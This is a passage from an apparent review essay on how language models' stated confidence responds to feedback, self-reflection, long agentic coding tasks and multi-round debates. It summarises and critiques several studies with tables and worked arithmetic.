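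A record of the whole game then preceded each new test question in the prompt. It listed the model's answers, confidence and scores, along with its running accuracy and average confidence, and labeled the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The test questions came from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, so they differed from the questions in the game. The table gives averages over the three tests, without and with the record.

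| Model | Accuracy: without | Accuracy: with | ECE: without | ECE: with | AUROC: without | AUROC: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.370 | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.520 | 0.507 | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |

The record of a model's own successes and failures reduced calibration error in all four models, from 0.311 to 0.279 on average. With worked examples, calibration error often fell only because accuracy rose, but here accuracy barely changed, so the models must have changed their confidence. For gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini, though, confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

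The improvement is small, considering that the prompt included a label describing the model as overconfident. When it had to answer without reasoning first, Llama 3.1-8B solved 12.8% of the GSM8K problems, with an ECE of 0.833. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%. With the record in its prompt, its average confidence was still about 89%, and its accuracy was 11.8%.

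Fang and colleagues' full method also tells the model to think step by step, and this instruction accounts for most of the drop in ECE. The instruction alone lowered average ECE to 0.166, and adding the record lowered it to 0.130. But the instruction also raised accuracy from 0.635 to 0.778, almost exactly as much as it lowered ECE. This would happen if the models got better at the tasks but stayed about as confident as before.

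Two further comparisons suggest that the models learned little from the details of the record. A game of 10 rounds often worked as well as one of 50, and a game of 100 rounds worsened Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.329 to 0.382. A Bayesian learner counting its successes would normally benefit from the extra rounds. Fang and colleagues suggest that long records crowd the context.

They also replaced the scoring rule with one that adds $c - \tfrac{1}{4}$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as rewarding honest confidence, but it doesn't. If a model is right with probability $q$, its expected score is

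$$(2q - 1)\big(c - \tfrac{1}{4}\big),$$

so whenever $q$ is above one half, the best policy is to state the highest confidence allowed. A model that had learned from these scores should have become more overconfident. Yet the two rules gave nearly the same calibration, with an average difference in ECE of only 0.011. The models were probably responding mainly to the label and the plain record of mistakes, and hardly at all to the points.

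A good test of this explanation would be to tell a well-calibrated model, falsely, that it had been overconfident. If its confidence fell just as much, the model would be doing something closer to following an instruction than to learning about itself. Kwon and colleagues ran that kind of control for accuracy when they flipped the rewards on earlier attempts.

### Feedback on single answers

Feedback could also help a model work out which of its answers to trust. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this with a memory task from psychology. In the first part of an episode, a model read some word pairs and completed others by supplying the second word. Later it had to say whether each second word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the episodes, it received feedback after each trial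 on whether it had been right.

The researchers used six open models: the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 16x17B. Each model went through 200 episodes in every condition.

Feedback barely changed average accuracy, which was 57.4% without it and 56.6% with it. Accuracy on the user's words fell from 76.3% to 56.5%, while accuracy on the model's own words rose from 38.5% to 56.7%. After adjusting for differences between models, Ranjan and colleagues found that feedback lowered confidence, most in longer episodes. Average confidence therefore dissociated from average accuracy, though lowering confidence was probably a reasonable response to being told of frequent mistakes.

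But feedback did not make confidence a better indicator of which answers were right. Within an episode, confidence was on average 0.06 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Across both kinds of episode, the difference was 0.001.

These differences are tiny. On a scale from 1 to 6, 0.06 is 1.2% of the range. A model would produce that difference by rating six in every hundred correct answers one point higher and everything else the same. The differences are statistically significant because they come from 4,519 episodes, but they are too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust. The models' confidence was almost unrelated to correctness in either condition, so it would be an exaggeration to say that feedback made them confident in their mistakes. Ratings were much higher for some models than for others.

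Llama 3.3 70B seems to show a sharper split between competence and confidence. With feedback in the shorter episodes, it became better at distinguishing the two sources, but the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.34, well below chance. Most of that result may come from pooling the model's own words with the user's. For example, if a model classifies 95% of its own words correctly and always rates them 4, and classifies 80% of the user's words correctly and always rates them 5, most of its mistakes have the higher rating. The AUROC is then 0.33, although confidence doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers within either group. Ranjan and colleagues give a similar explanation, and report that Llama's confidence about the user's words alone became more informative with feedback.

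The most dramatic effect of feedback was on competence. Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers, often attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. Feedback also made models much more likely to miscopy the user's words. In addition to whether an answer was correct, the feedback messages covered whether a rating was within the allowed range and, in the first part, whether the model had followed the instructions. Some of the harm may therefore come from extra text that was hard to interpret rather than from knowledge of success or failure.

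### Looking back without being told the score

People can often tell that a test went badly before they see the results. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared this ability in people and chatbots in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In three experiments, participants did a short practice round with feedback and predicted their score in the main round. They then completed that round without feedback and estimated their score again.

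The first of these experiments used 20 hand-drawn sketches of everyday words. The other two used 22 obscure trivia questions and 30 questions about an unnamed university, each with two possible answers. The researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on each set of questions. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| Task | Participant | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
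|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| 30 university questions | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
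| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

People lowered their estimates in all three experiments. The chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases, and only Haiku lowered its estimate, both times it was tested. The most extreme case was Gemini, which identified fewer than one in 20 sketches and then raised its estimate from 10 to 14. It had probably done just as badly in practice, where it learned the correct answer to each of five sketches. If those were as hard for it as the others, it had nearly a four in five chance of getting all five wrong. After that practice, it still expected to identify 10 of the next 20.

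People do differ from models here, but the difference is less clear-cut than some accounts suggest. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article by Bittel, Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate 16. In the actual trivia experiment, people started out well calibrated and ended up underconfident, with an estimate below the 11 correct answers they would expect from guessing. With the sketches, their average estimate fell by only 0.23. The accuracy of individual estimates improved more convincingly, as the typical gap between a person's estimate and score shrank from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's grew from 1.47 to 3.67.

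A higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. Sonnet 3.5 had underestimated its score on the trivia questions, and its later, higher estimate was closer.

In the Psychonomic Society podcast episode *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer's explanation is that people notice how easy or hard each question felt, while chatbots seem to lack that feeling. Gemini's ratings of individual sketches complicate this account. They separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.74), although it had only about 28 right answers in 600. The conversation therefore contained some information about difficulty that Gemini did not use to estimate its total. However, the ratings may all have been too high, in which case adding them up would also have given far too large a total.

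### Confidence during a long task

Software work is a better test of this kind of learning, because a model can run its code and see what happens. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix a bug in an existing program. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

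The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning. The five Claude models included Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, so the contract experiment's restriction did not apply here.

An overconfident model that learned sensibly from its progress would become less confident on average. Let $p$ be its first estimate and $q$ its true success rate. Suppose its estimate later averages $a$ on tasks it will solve and $b$ on tasks it won't. A Bayesian expects no change on average, so $pa + (1-p)b = p$. The average it actually reaches is

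$$qa + (1-q)b = p - (p-q)(a-b).$$

With $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, average confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.65. The fall is larger when the evidence better distinguishes success from failure.

Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although it was the weakest model in the experiment. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two kinds of task apart; the exception was GPT-5.1 with reasoning.

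Several Sonnet models had a much better AUROC when they reflected on the fix they had submitted than just before they submitted it. In general, models that used reasoning were no better calibrated than the others and no better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The upward drift is evidence against the view that a model's confidence follows what it has learned. It fits better with the idea that confidence rises as the model commits to an approach, because as a model works on one approach for dozens of steps, its context fills with text written as if that approach were correct. But Barkan and colleagues did not measure how settled the answers were, so this explanation is a conjecture.

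### Confidence over rounds of debate

In a debate, researchers can measure average overconfidence without knowing who won. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, the other has 30%, so the two estimates should average 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) uses this to study how confidence changes as arguments accumulate.

The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's chat model, a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B. Each debate had opening speeches, rebuttals and closing speeches. After each of its own speeches, a model placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. It had read the other side's earlier speeches but not the one from the current round, and it never learned how any judge had scored it.

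The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In three of the set-ups, each model debated a copy of itself, so neither side could be the stronger debater.

| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies told the chance was 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
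| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Average confidence rose in every set-up, while the average chance of winning stayed at 50%. By the same arithmetic as for the software tasks, models whose confidence began above 50% should have become less confident as the debate revealed which side was stronger.

Prasad and Nguyen call the rise anti-Bayesian because opposing arguments should moderate extreme confidence. That reasoning is too simple, since a single debater may have good reason to become more confident if the opponent argues badly, but a rise in the average over both sides can't be right. The exact size of the error is less certain because the instructions described the bets as amounts of money, and a bet is not quite the same as a probability. In addition, when copies of a model could see each other's bets, a fifth of the private explanations that gave a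 number didn't match the bet.

This design can't show whether the more confident side was usually the better one. Prasad and Nguyen had AI judges rate the debates between different models, but the judges disagreed with one another, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time.

When models debating copies of themselves were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at the right level but still rose during the debate. They had learned nothing that could justify the rise, since each was still debating a copy of itself. The text added to the context was mostly argument, and each model had written half of that argument in support of its own side.

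Prompting the debaters to consider explicitly why their opponent might win worked better. Their average confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1. Telling debaters that they faced a highly skilled opponent, which was actually another copy of the same model, limited the rise to 6.7 points but left their opening confidence at 63.9.
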